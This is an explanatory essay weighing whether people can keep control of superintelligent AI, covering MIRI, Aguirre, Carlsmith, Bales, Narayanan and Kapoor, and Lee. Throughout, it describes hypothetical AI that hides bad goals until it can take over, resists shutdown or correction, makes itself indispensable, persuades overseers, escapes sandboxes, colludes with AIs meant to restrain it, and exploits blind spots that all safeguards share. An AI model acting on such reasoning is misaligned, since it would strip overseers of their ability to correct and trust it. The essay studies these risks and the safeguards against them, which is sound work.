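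## The argument that people cannot control something far more capable than themselves

Many researchers who expect people to lose control of a superintelligence argue from strategy and power, and never mention the halting problem. They predict that a superintelligence will have goals nobody chose, that these goals will give it reasons to resist interference, and that it will plan well enough to defeat people as surely as a chess engine beats an amateur.

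*Precedents for the unprecedented*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar lesson from history. When a much smarter and better organised agent enters a domain, it typically rebuilds it to suit itself, and the original inhabitants cannot undo the change. The comparison is imperfect because those inhabitants had not built the newcomer and could not study or limit it before it arrived, whereas people can do all three with AI. More detailed versions of the argument try to show that these advantages would not be enough to keep AI under control.

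### Goals that nobody chose

One of the fullest statements of this argument is *The Problem*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has studied AI alignment for two decades, published on its website in February 2025. It starts from how developers make modern AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but they "grow" a neural network by using an algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs score well. They choose the algorithm, the data and the scoring, but don't directly choose any goals that form inside the network.

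Outer alignment means picking the right goal for an AI, and inner alignment means getting a particular goal into it. People often picture the danger as a genie that grants a wish too literally, which is a failure of outer alignment. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem, because developers do not yet know how to give an AI the goal they choose.

MIRI's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, but it produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food. Those tastes were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Likewise, an AI trained to earn approval might come to pursue something else that accompanied approval during training, and the difference might show only when the AI had new options.

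The analogy shows that training can miss its target, but not how often or how badly it will. MIRI itself grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. Developers can also inspect a model and retrain it, which evolution could not do. And evolution didn't miss entirely, since most parents care about their children.

### Instrumental convergence

MIRI expects a superintelligence to be goal-oriented, which means only that it persistently steers the world towards some outcome. Stockfish, a chess program, does this on a chessboard without any feelings about winning. Companies want AI that can complete long projects, which requires it to keep finding ways around obstacles. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall.

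Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources and to keep others from stopping them. Money, energy and computers help with almost any goal. An AI that is switched off or given a different goal will no longer pursue its original one, so that goal gives it a reason to prevent both. People who remain free to act might also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would be a serious competitor.

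Suppose an AI assigns value $V$ to completing its task and expects a 10 per cent chance that people will stop it first. Its expected value is $0.9V$. If it reduces that chance to 5 per cent, its expected value rises to $0.95V$. The gain is 5 per cent of $V$ whether the task is to cure a disease or to manufacture paperclips.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives three conditions for this reasoning to apply to a human veto. The AI must treat its goal as settled, the goal must not depend on the survival and welfare of the people who hold the veto, and the AI must not see being overruled as a way to correct its mistakes. An AI that took an order to stop as evidence that it was mistaken would have a reason to preserve the veto, and some designs for corrigible AI try to use this.

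Giving an AI the goal of protecting human welfare removes only part of the danger. *The Veto Variable* points out that such an AI has no reason to kill the people who might overrule it, but it may still have a reason to make them less likely to overrule it, which it could do without harming anyone. In the extreme case, people would still have a veto but would never be able to use it.

However, the calculation leaves out the effort of tampering with a veto and the risk that people notice and respond. Instrumental convergence gives an AI one reason to resist control, but other reasons may outweigh it.

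### No second try

Engineers usually make a new technology reliable by letting it fail and then fixing it. Developers have made current AI systems fairly obedient this way, but MIRI argues that they cannot do the same with a superintelligence if an early failure kills everyone or leaves nobody able to correct it.

Testing weaker systems first would help only if their behaviour predicted what stronger ones would do. MIRI compares such testing to watching someone play a board game to find out whether they would abuse real power. A system with no chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that has a chance. An AI with bad goals could behave as well as one with good goals until it had an opportunity to take over.

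How much a successful test proves therefore depends on how well an AI with bad goals can hide them. Suppose developers think there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI has good goals, and that an AI with good goals always passes. If an AI with bad goals always passes too, the chance remains 50 per cent after a pass. If an AI with bad goals passes only half the time, a pass raises the chance of good goals to about 67 per cent. MIRI expects the first deceptive AIs to be bad at deception, so tests may catch some of them. It worries that people will find these clumsy attempts reassuring, and that later systems will be much better at deception.

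MIRI concedes that complete isolation could keep a superintelligence harmless, but would also make it useless. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response, and conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence yet. The 90 per cent figure is their judgement rather than the result of a calculation, and it requires every major part of the argument to be very likely. If three independent premises each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, there would be only about a 51 per cent chance that all three were true.

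### What meaningful control would require

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, sets a standard for control in *Control Inversion* (2025). His version of "meaningful human control" requires five things:

- comprehensibility, so that people can understand the system
- goal modification, so that they can change what it pursues
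- behavioural boundaries, which limit what it does
- decision override, which lets people reverse its choices
- emergency shutdown

Control can be valuable without meeting every requirement on this demanding list. A hospital cannot rewrite a surgeon's goals, and its managers may not understand all her reasoning, but they can restrict her to certain operations, overrule her and suspend her.

Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not control a superintelligence to this standard. One is that trying to control it would put people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and they would lose whatever limits they had initially placed on it. This argument relies on the AI resisting control, so it depends on something like MIRI's account of where the AI's goals come from.

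Aguirre also argues that people would lose meaningful control even if the AI were perfectly aligned and did not resist them, because it would think too fast, too deeply and in too complex a way for them to direct it.

Aguirre's remaining argument is about the circumstances in which companies develop AI. Competition makes developers hurry, customers have economic reasons to delegate more decisions to AI, and AI systems may spread on their own. These pressures don't show that control is impossible, because people could choose differently, but they can lead people to neglect or abandon the measures that control depends on.

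*Control Inversion* does describe one way developers might keep control, which is to use formally verified systems, build them with extreme care, and expand their capability gradually. Aguirre thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. His prediction that AI will "absorb power" instead of granting it therefore applies to AI built the way developers are building it now, not to every possible superintelligence.

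### A chief executive who runs fifty times too slowly

To show how speed undermines control, Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose rapidly growing company runs 50 times as fast as she does. Her staff complete a 40-hour working week in 48 minutes of her time. A ten-minute phone call with her takes more than eight hours of theirs. If she sleeps for eight hours while the company keeps working, nearly 17 days pass in the office.

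She also has too much to read. If each of 100 departments sends her one page for each of its own working days, she receives 5,000 pages during each of her eight-hour days, or about ten a minute. She could ask for summaries, but would then depend on the people who wrote them.

MIRI assumes a much greater difference. It pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. At that speed, a 40-hour work week would take 14.4 seconds, and a calendar week would allow almost 200 years of thinking.

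Thinking faster does not speed up everything else by the same amount. MIRI points out that a car 100 times faster would not make a shopping trip 100 times faster, because of traffic and time spent in the shop. If thinking takes up 90 per cent of a research project and waiting for physical experiments takes up the rest, making the thinking 10,000 times faster would make the whole project only about ten times faster. But MIRI also argues that a fast thinker would find ways to need fewer experiments, and would favour small machines that can run them quickly.

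The speed argument shows that people could not approve every action of such a system, but control doesn't always require them to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people who intervene need enough information, enough time and a workable way to stop the activity, and that limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed responses can reduce how much they must do themselves. The chief executive could tell her bank to reject any payment above a certain sum unless she has signed for it. The rule works however fast her staff are, as long as the bank enforces it and the staff cannot bypass it.

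Unlike the executive, people could also slow an AI down or pause it. Both measures cause delays, and a company that waits for its chief executive's signature loses business to one that does not, so Aguirre's point about competition also applies here. Automated monitors avoid most of the delay, but then people have to trust the monitors. Experiments on weaker overseers can test how far that trust is justified.

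### Losing control to a loyal machine

Yampolskiy argues that people who always defer to a superior adviser are no longer in charge. This applies to the chief executive too, even if her staff are completely loyal. She cannot follow most of what they do, so she has little basis for rejecting their advice, and the company usually does better when she accepts it. The staff therefore run the company, although she keeps her title and legal powers.

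*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the same drift in government. A corrigible superintelligence would accept limits it could overcome, but its governance would gradually displace people's as it outperformed them on more problems. The paper compares this to emergency powers, such as those of Roman dictators, which have tended to expand and become normal when the conditions restraining them weakened.

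An AI can also obey every order to shut down and still avoid shutdown. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) calls a person "vigilant" if they request shutdown whenever it is needed. If the AI makes itself indispensable, shutting it down would do serious damage, so even a vigilant person need not request it. For example, a hospital might hand over its pharmacy, rotas and patient records to an AI and dismiss the staff who used to manage them. The hospital could still switch the AI off, but patients might die as a result.

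In Carey and Everitt's analysis, an AI that manipulated a vigilant person in this way would also have to do enough good to be worth keeping running. People might therefore be better off overall but lose the practical ability to change course. Some AI developers appear to accept such an outcome. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected people to lose power permanently to an AI he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo found this way of thinking was not unusual in San Francisco, though a few conversations do not show how common it is.

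This part of the case is harder to answer by improving the AI's goals, because it applies even if the goals are good. But the process depends on what people choose to delegate and whether they can take it back. Voters do not understand most of what a civil service does, yet they can dismiss the government that directs it. The hospital could keep enough trained staff to run the pharmacy for a month without the AI, and practise doing so. This would be expensive, and it would become harder as the AI took on work that no person could do.

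### "No possible world"

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, makes a stronger claim, that there is no possible world in which people control a superintelligence. Rudnick's argument has ten steps, which reduce to four:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who solves the control problem limits what a superintelligence can do.
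3. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. A human who solved the control problem would therefore be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts its definition.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so the argument depends on the third step. Rudnick acknowledges that it is false of intelligent beings in general. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, for example, is no more intelligent than an ant, but it controls the ants it infects by growing through their muscles and making them bite down on a leaf high above the ground, where the fungus can spread. Rudnick therefore restricts the premise to superintelligences, and suggests that above some threshold only intelligence can limit intelligence.

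No superintelligence exists to provide a counterexample, but the premise still needs support. Rudnick compares control to a fair game of chess against AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player. Rudnick argues that people can win only by being more intelligent or by cheating, and that the only rules in the real world are the laws of physics, which nobody can break. But the laws of physics do not give both sides equal starting positions. If AlphaZero had only its king, it could never checkmate a beginner, however well it played. People who build an AI likewise have some choice about the resources it starts with.

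Rudnick considers two ways people might limit a superintelligence. They could give an AI a goal while it was still weak, and it might keep that goal as it became more capable. Or a superintelligence might consent to human limits. Rudnick replies that neither is "significant" control, which must result from human intervention and last as long as the AI does. The AI could change its mind, or a cosmic ray could alter its memory and so change its goal.

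These possibilities show that such control might fail. To prove that control is logically impossible, Rudnick would have to show that it must fail in every possible world. But there is no contradiction in a world where the AI never changes its mind and no cosmic ray hits the wrong part of its memory. The argument works better as a warning that control may end if it depends on the AI's consent.

### When seeking power makes sense for an AI

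The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but thinks many discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of his own, have been too vague. In an essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he lists the conditions an AI would have to meet before it sought power in the way people fear.

Some conditions concern agency. The AI must be able to make plans, its plans must drive its behaviour, it must stick to them long enough to carry them out, and it must consider plans that involve taking power. Others concern motivation. The AI must care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful. If an AI has ten minutes to finish a coding task, it may not have time to break into other computers and use them.

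The AI's incentives must also favour taking power over its best alternative. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal 10 million dollars. She thinks she has about an even chance of getting away with it, and would have to spend the rest of her life in hiding. Each thing she weighs has a counterpart that people could try to change in an AI:

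| What matters | For the employee | For an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How much she likes her job and salary | Give it goals that ordinary work can satisfy |
| Ambition | How much she wants the money and a life on the run | Avoid goals that always reward having more |
| Inhibition | How much she dislikes lying and stealing | Train it to avoid deception and theft |
| Aversion to failure | How much she fears getting caught | Make failed attempts costly by its own standards |
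| Chance of success | About 50 per cent | Strengthen security and monitoring |

A simple inequality combines these factors. Let $p$ be the chance of success, $G$ the value of the power gained, $I$ the cost of violating inhibitions along the way, $F$ the cost of failure, and $S$ the value of behaving well. Taking power makes sense only if

$$p(G-I)-(1-p)F>S$$

Suppose $G$ is 120, $I$ is 20, $F$ is 100 and $S$ is 50. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, the left-hand side is zero, so the theft isn't worth attempting. It becomes worthwhile only when the chance is above 75 per cent. Overseers could therefore prevent the theft without making it impossible or removing every wish to commit it. Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime in much the same way, by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

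The classic argument is strongest if the AI has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to achieve complete world domination. If it could take over easily and by many routes, its probability of success, $p$, would be close to 1, and the consequences of failure would hardly matter to its decision. It could also choose a route that avoided its inhibitions. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be enough to make it try.

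Carlsmith finds it plausible, but not certain, that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if AI capabilities rose very fast. Other AIs would already exist, including slightly weaker ones that had helped improve security, and competing projects might not be far behind. He also thinks people could get much useful work from AI systems that lack some of the dangerous traits, such as long-term goals.

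Carlsmith's framework is less reassuring about the overall situation. Companies are trying to build AI that plans and pursues long projects, so he expects future systems to meet, or nearly meet, the agency and motivation conditions by default. He also expects that people will eventually keep power only if they restrict what AIs can do or if AIs choose not to seek power. If other AIs do most of the restricting, they might cooperate with the AI they are supposed to restrain, or each might independently stop following instructions. So although his conditions identify places to intervene, the interventions may not succeed.

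### Whether people lose the power that AI gains

If AI systems gained a great deal of power, people would not necessarily lose theirs. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over others, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, from the power to achieve things. Someone who is under another person's illegitimate power loses power. But a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential while patients also become able to do more. Instrumental convergence implies that AI systems will seek the power to achieve things, so showing that people will lose power requires a further argument.

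Bales describes three harms that people might suffer from advanced AI. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people can no longer build good lives for themselves, perhaps because they lack food or shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. People could suffer one of these without the others. For example, if AI systems took over the rest of the galaxy and left the Earth to people, humanity would have little say in the future of civilisation but might still flourish there.

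An AI might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from threatening it. For this to make sense, the AI must be in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where it is strong enough to control people but still has something to gain or fear from them. Force must also work better than trade. Nations often trade instead of fighting because war does damage even to the winner, and an AI that attacked people might face retaliation from them and from AI systems they still controlled.

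MIRI does not find the prospect of trade reassuring. Under the law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker partner. But that does not mean trade is better than taking the partner's resources. Suppose a person produces ten units of useful work a day, and the land and energy supporting that person could instead run machines that produce 1,000. An AI that didn't care about people would gain more by taking the land and energy. MIRI's example is the horse, which people largely stopped using for work once they had cars.

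This route does not require a Goldilocks zone, because an AI can deprive people of resources even if it neither needs people nor fears them. Bales thinks the route does require some AI systems to have very broad goals. A system whose goal is to give good advice on one share trade in the next minute needs few resources, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, can always use more. Many systems with modest goals might also use up the resources together, but Bales sets this possibility aside.

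Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are vastly more capable than people and pursue unbounded goals, but that existing arguments for these assumptions are speculative. He expects that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to prevent it.

### Which premises carry the argument

The prediction of a hostile takeover depends most on the premises that some AI systems will have far-reaching goals that do not include human welfare, and that taking power will serve those goals better than cooperating. A large capability gap between AI and people makes the second premise more likely, but does not prove it if people or other AIs can still stop an attempt.

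Researchers can gather evidence about AI systems' goals by examining how the systems behave in unfamiliar situations and whether training changes more than their surface behaviour. They can also test whether systems resist correction. But they cannot safely test how a superintelligence would behave with a real opportunity to take over, so drawing conclusions about stronger systems from weaker ones requires a theory as well as experiments. MIRI says nobody is close to having such a theory.

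The speed of progress affects whether one AI could gain an overwhelming lead before people or rival systems could respond. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The problem* objected that its overall case relies on a very fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Slower progress would give people more chances to find and correct failures, but also more time to become dependent on AI. People can measure the pace of progress as it happens, but past measurements would give little warning of a sudden acceleration.

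The argument about a loyal machine could hold even if both premises about takeover are false. It depends on whether people keep the knowledge, institutions and spare capacity they would need to take back what they have delegated. Researchers can study this now in organisations that already use AI.

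## The argument that people and organisations can stay in control

Some researchers conclude that people can keep control of advanced AI by fairly ordinary means. They reason from how hospitals, banks and governments adopt new technology, whereas pessimists about control usually start from what a superintelligence could do. The fullest case for control is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

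Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy over several decades. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They expect accidents, and want organisations to make them rarer and less damaging. A proof that total containment is impossible therefore doesn't refute them, because they argue that failures can be kept rare and that people can recover from them.

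### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate. They argue that nobody can rank species on a single scale of intelligence, and that what matters is power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people who lived before farming, but knowledge and tools have given them the power to change the planet's climate.

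On this view, the path to disaster has two steps:

1. AI systems become more capable, and this gives them more power.
2. Powerful AI systems act against people's interests, and people lose control.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability is likely to increase indefinitely. People could then either keep AI from becoming too powerful or make it use its power well. Those who expect a superintelligence rely on alignment to do the second, because they assume that a capable enough AI will become powerful whatever people do. Narayanan and Kapoor favour the first, which would let AI become more capable while limiting its power.

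Suppose an AI can draft better contracts than any lawyer. It has power over a firm's business only if somebody lets it sign them, or if it finds a way to sign them without permission. The firm decides whether to give permission. Preventing the AI from signing without permission takes good security, and a more capable AI requires better security.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to grant power slowly, and only to systems that have proved reliable in less important work. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. MIRI objects that an AI with bad goals might behave well until it had real power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine the inside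 of a system, though they add that this depends on how the system is designed and how much people invest in understanding it. They also point out that advances in AI improve the detection of deception.

Relying on an AI's good judgement to prevent harm can make it harder to limit the AI's power. If someone asks an AI to write a persuasive email, the AI cannot tell whether the person is a marketer or a fraudster. A developer who relies on the AI's judgement therefore has a reason to give it more information, such as the user's search history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this gives the AI more access and so more power. They would withhold that information and stop the fraud elsewhere, with email filters, browser warnings and staff training. They expect such defences to help against a misaligned AI as well as a criminal.

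### People who use AI

Whether people can block the first step depends on how far AI surpasses the people trying to restrain it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, and deny that AI is more intelligent than those people in any useful sense. People have always become more capable by adopting tools, and AI is one of them. An auditor with good software can check accounts that they could not check by hand. When AI improves, the people using it become more capable too, so the capability gap need not widen.

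Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that chess is an exception. A person working with a chess engine can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. They attribute this to the engine's speed, and think few real-world tasks depend on speed in the same way. When a task does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in control of the whole system.

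Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many tasks have a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, nobody can predict the roll of a fair die more than one time in six. They argue that trained people are already close to such a limit in forecasting political events. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at this, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are testable, and AI has since come much closer to the best human forecasters. Persuasion matters because most methods of control involve a person whom an AI might persuade. Narayanan and Kapoor think existing tests provide little evidence about this danger, because participants have almost nothing to lose. In one test, the most that participants could lose was a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

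The comparison with people who use AI is fair, but it assumes that they can trust the AI they use. A chess amateur who checks a grandmaster's moves with an engine relies on the engine's output to reflect its actual analysis. An assistant that is a copy of the AI it checks may have the same faults. Overseers therefore need either assistants they have good reason to trust or tools too simple to deceive them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simpler and more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable ones, which researchers can test. Without such assistants, "people with AI" could include people who merely accept the AI's answers, like a chess player who always follows the engine.

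### Between full delegation and constant approval

Narayanan and Kapoor criticise discussions of control for concentrating on two extremes, in which people either leave safety decisions to an aligned AI while it works or must approve its every action. Constant approval removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving everything without reading it or a less careful competitor wins the business. Engineers already use many methods between these extremes.

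Some methods of control set limits or look for faults before a system acts. Under the principle of least privilege, each worker or program has access only to what its task requires. A hotel cleaner's key opens the bedrooms on one floor but not the safe, and an AI that sorts invoices can do its job without being able to pay them. Developers now also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, to check code that AI has written. This is much easier than proving that the AI itself is safe. Auditors can check how well an AI system meets its stated goals before it is used and at intervals afterwards, as mechanics do with aircraft.

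Other methods work while the system is running. Monitoring alerts a person when a system departs from its expected behaviour, as a heart monitor alerts a nurse. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-speed automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices move too far. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when something breaks. A train's air brakes, for example, need pressure to stay off, so a burst hose stops the train. An AI agent could similarly be built to stop whenever it loses contact with its monitor.

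Making actions reversible helps after a failure. A word processor keeps earlier versions so that a writer can restore them. An AI could archive files instead of deleting them, or hold payments for a day so that somebody could cancel them. Narayanan and Kapoor add ideas from AI safety research, such as AI systems that judge proposed actions or refer risky decisions to a person.

Fail-safes and circuit breakers come from system safety, a branch of engineering for preventing accidents in complex systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from this field to AI. The method treats machines and the people around them as a single control structure, and helps people responsible for safety find possible causes of a loss of control within it. For example, an off-switch may work but be useless at night because the night shift has no authority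 to use it.

None of these methods is perfect, so Narayanan and Kapoor would combine them. If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and their failures are independent, only 0.1 per cent of dangerous actions get past all three. If all three miss the same actions, 10 per cent still get through. Engineers can often make accidental failures nearly independent, because a burst hose does not make a signal fail. But an AI working against its overseers would look for actions that every safeguard missed.

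The methods also differ in how much people must understand. Auditors and monitors have to recognise a failure. Limits on access still work when nobody can follow what the AI is doing, as long as it cannot get around them. This makes them more promising as AI becomes more capable, but they also restrict how much useful work the AI can do.

### Control as a job

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs once involved manual labour, but factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. They also quote the sociologist Karen Levy, who describes what lorry drivers do besides driving, such as inspecting their vehicles twice a day, keeping food at the right temperature, securing loads and dealing with customers.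 Motorway driving will be much easier to automate than most of these tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more time specifying what they want. It is difficult to describe a software product completely, and an AI that builds software faster does not make the description easier. Companies will be tempted to let AI handle whole projects without this human involvement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting risks will discourage them.

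Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. They cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo released its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety contributed to these outcomes, though three companies are too few to establish this.

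Crashes are also unusually visible, and investigators can often trace them to a fault in the car. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media turned out differently, because researchers still dispute which harms its algorithms cause, and companies had less reason to be careful. They therefore want regulation where the market falls short, and they exclude military AI from their analysis. But the market argument has another weakness, which is that customers only punish mistakes they notice. If an AI performs well while its owner gradually loses the ability to overrule it, customers have no reason to leave, and competitors may feel pressure to give up control too.

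### Design and accountability

In *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientists Bryson and Theodorou argue that the legal and technical problems of control are "fairly well understood". In their view, the real difficulty is finding the social and political will to hold people accountable for the AI they build and use.

On the technical side, Bryson and Theodorou argue that designers can decide which parts of a system may learn or plan, and fix the rest. A driverless car might have one module that stores the map, another that learns about traffic, and a third that controls the wheels. The traffic module can keep learning without altering the map or moving the car. Such limits also make learning more efficient, because the system has fewer possibilities to search. They add that no chess program represents its own power switch or has access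 to a gun, so none will shoot a person who tries to turn it off.

This is true of chess programs, but less true of the AI that companies have built since. A large language model is a single network that learns about chess, power switches and guns from the same text, and designers cannot confine what it learns to one module. They can still decide which files, accounts and machines the model may use. In a modern AI agent, they therefore have to limit the model's access, rather than build the limits into the AI itself as Bryson and Theodorou wanted.

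Their legal argument has held up better. Law works mainly by deterrence, they argue, which depends on people's fear of punishment and disgrace, and no one could build a machine that was certain to suffer from a penalty in the same way. If the law held the AI itself responsible, its owners could use it like a shell company to avoid liability for their own decisions. Bryson and Theodorou would therefore hold the people who build, own or operate an AI responsible for what it does. This gives those people a reason to use the available methods of control, but it can't supply methods that don't yet exist. It also can't be enforced after a disaster that destroys the courts.

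### Managing AI agents like employees

The journalist Timothy Lee makes a more practical case in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI in 2025. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others had warned that competition might force organisations to stop checking AI decisions. Lee replies that people have always delegated work to others who might pursue their own goals, and have developed many ways to supervise them.

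He had run into this problem himself while using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software. It kept asking him to approve commands he did not understand, so he began giving it blanket permission for many of them. He was reassured that the agent could only reach files in one folder. Some other coding agents work in a sandbox, a separate virtual computer, and their users can delete the result if they dislike it.

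Lee argues that least privilege is easier to apply to AI than to people. An employee does many different tasks in a week, so restricting her access too tightly will keep getting in her way. A company can create a new copy of an AI agent for each task and give it only the access that task requires.

Software companies also have procedures for catching human mistakes before they do much harm. They keep old versions of their code, run automatic tests, ask an experienced programmer to review changes, and release updates to a few users first. If a company with a million users starts with 1 per cent of them, a serious fault initially affects 10,000 people. Other organisations handle important decisions similarly, by writing a proposal, reviewing it and only then carrying it out.

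Review often takes little time compared with the work that follows it. In Lee's example, an AI designs a factory in five minutes, but building it still takes months or years. If construction takes two years, a month of review adds only about 4 per cent to the total time. The review may also improve the factory, because the chief executive may not realise that she left out an important requirement until she sees the plans. Lee argues that people will always have some knowledge and preferences that the AI lacks, however intelligent it is.

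The factory is a favourable example because its last stage is slow. In the discussion below Lee's essay, one reader pointed out that nobody wants a bodyguard who waits for approval, especially if the attacker's AI doesn't wait. Someone replied that machines should make the split-second decisions and people the strategic ones, much as a self-driving car controls its braking but not its destination. This division works if the important decisions are slow, but it offers less protection if many fast decisions can together determine the outcome before anyone has time to change the strategy.

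Lee accepts that AI agents can lie and pursue hidden aims, as researchers have shown in artificial situations. He considers this a familiar problem, because organisations already protect themselves against dishonest executives. But he addresses only the fear that people will gradually delegate too much to AI. He does not argue that the same methods would control a superintelligence, because he does not believe one is coming.

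### The size of the gap

Critics reply that the whole argument assumes AI will be only slightly more capable than the people controlling it. Another reader of Lee's essay objected that a sandbox works only if the AI cannot break out of it, and human approval works only if the AI cannot talk people into approving. A defender answered that many programmers could already escape the sandboxes they work in, and that companies manage them without much trouble. However, those programmers know they could lose their jobs or go to prison, and an AI might not care about either.

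The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a group of AI forecasters, makes the same objection with an example from security. Passwords and spam filters protect a company against ordinary criminals, but they would not stop a national intelligence service determined to get in. Intelligence services have excellent security themselves, yet they still worry about whether their staff are loyal. The AI Futures Project thinks people should likewise make sure that a superintelligence doesn't want to harm them. The example also supports control, though, because intelligence services restrict what even trusted officers can see.

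The AI Futures Project also sees no reason why AI should stop improving at about the human level. The best person in a city usually outperforms the best person in a village, and better tools keep raising the record. Someone looking for the limit of forecasting skill in 1980 might have placed it at the level of that era's pundits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misses their point. They do not think biology fixes human ability, and they expect better tools to help people as well as AI. The dispute is then about whether people still add anything when AI is much better than they are. In chess people no longer do, and neither side has shown how many other tasks will be like chess.

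AI systems could be hard to oversee even if they were not much more intelligent than people. Another reader of Lee's essay imagined systems that were barely better than human experts but ran 100 times as fast and cost one cent an hour, compared with about 100 dollars for an expert. If an expert spent one minute checking each hour of the AI's work, the check would cost about 1.67 dollars, or 167 times as much as the work. The checked work would still be about 60 times cheaper than an expert's, so a company could easily afford the check, but a rival that skipped it would have much lower costs. There might also be too few people to do the checking. If AI systems did a trillion person-years of expert work in a year, everyone on earth would have to review more than 100 person-years of it. Beyond some scale, people can check only samples or must leave most of the checking to other AI systems.

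The two camps agree on more than this exchange suggests. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three forecasters from the other side in calling for control methods that would work even if alignment failed. They all thought people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. But the forecasters expected these methods to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman, and thought alignment would be essential by then. The AI Futures Project values control in the meantime because it gives people time to find something better.

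Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors also agreed in the joint essay that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade. The essay defined strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this to happen within a decade, because they think an AI would have to learn from long experience in the real world to become so capable.

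### Slow change and lasting control

Much of *AI as Normal Technology* is about how slowly new inventions spread. Factories took almost 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly repeated what doctors already knew. Such failures make hospitals cautious, which gives people time to learn.

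However, people can also lose control slowly. Suppose that each year an organisation hands AI 5 per cent of the decisions that people still make. There would be no sudden change to notice, but after 30 years people would make only about 21 per cent of the decisions they once made. As with the hospital that came to rely on a loyal AI, their control would depend on whether they could take back the rest, and slow adoption does not by itself preserve that ability.

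The average speed of adoption may also matter less than how quickly the boldest users adopt AI. The AI Futures Project argues that AI laboratories face few regulations, know how to use their own models, and can adopt them immediately to speed up further research. It also cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide instead cites an American Medical Association survey, in which only about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The figures differ partly because they measure different uses of AI. Even the lower figure is weak evidence about control, because a doctor who asks for a second opinion may weigh it carefully or simply accept it.

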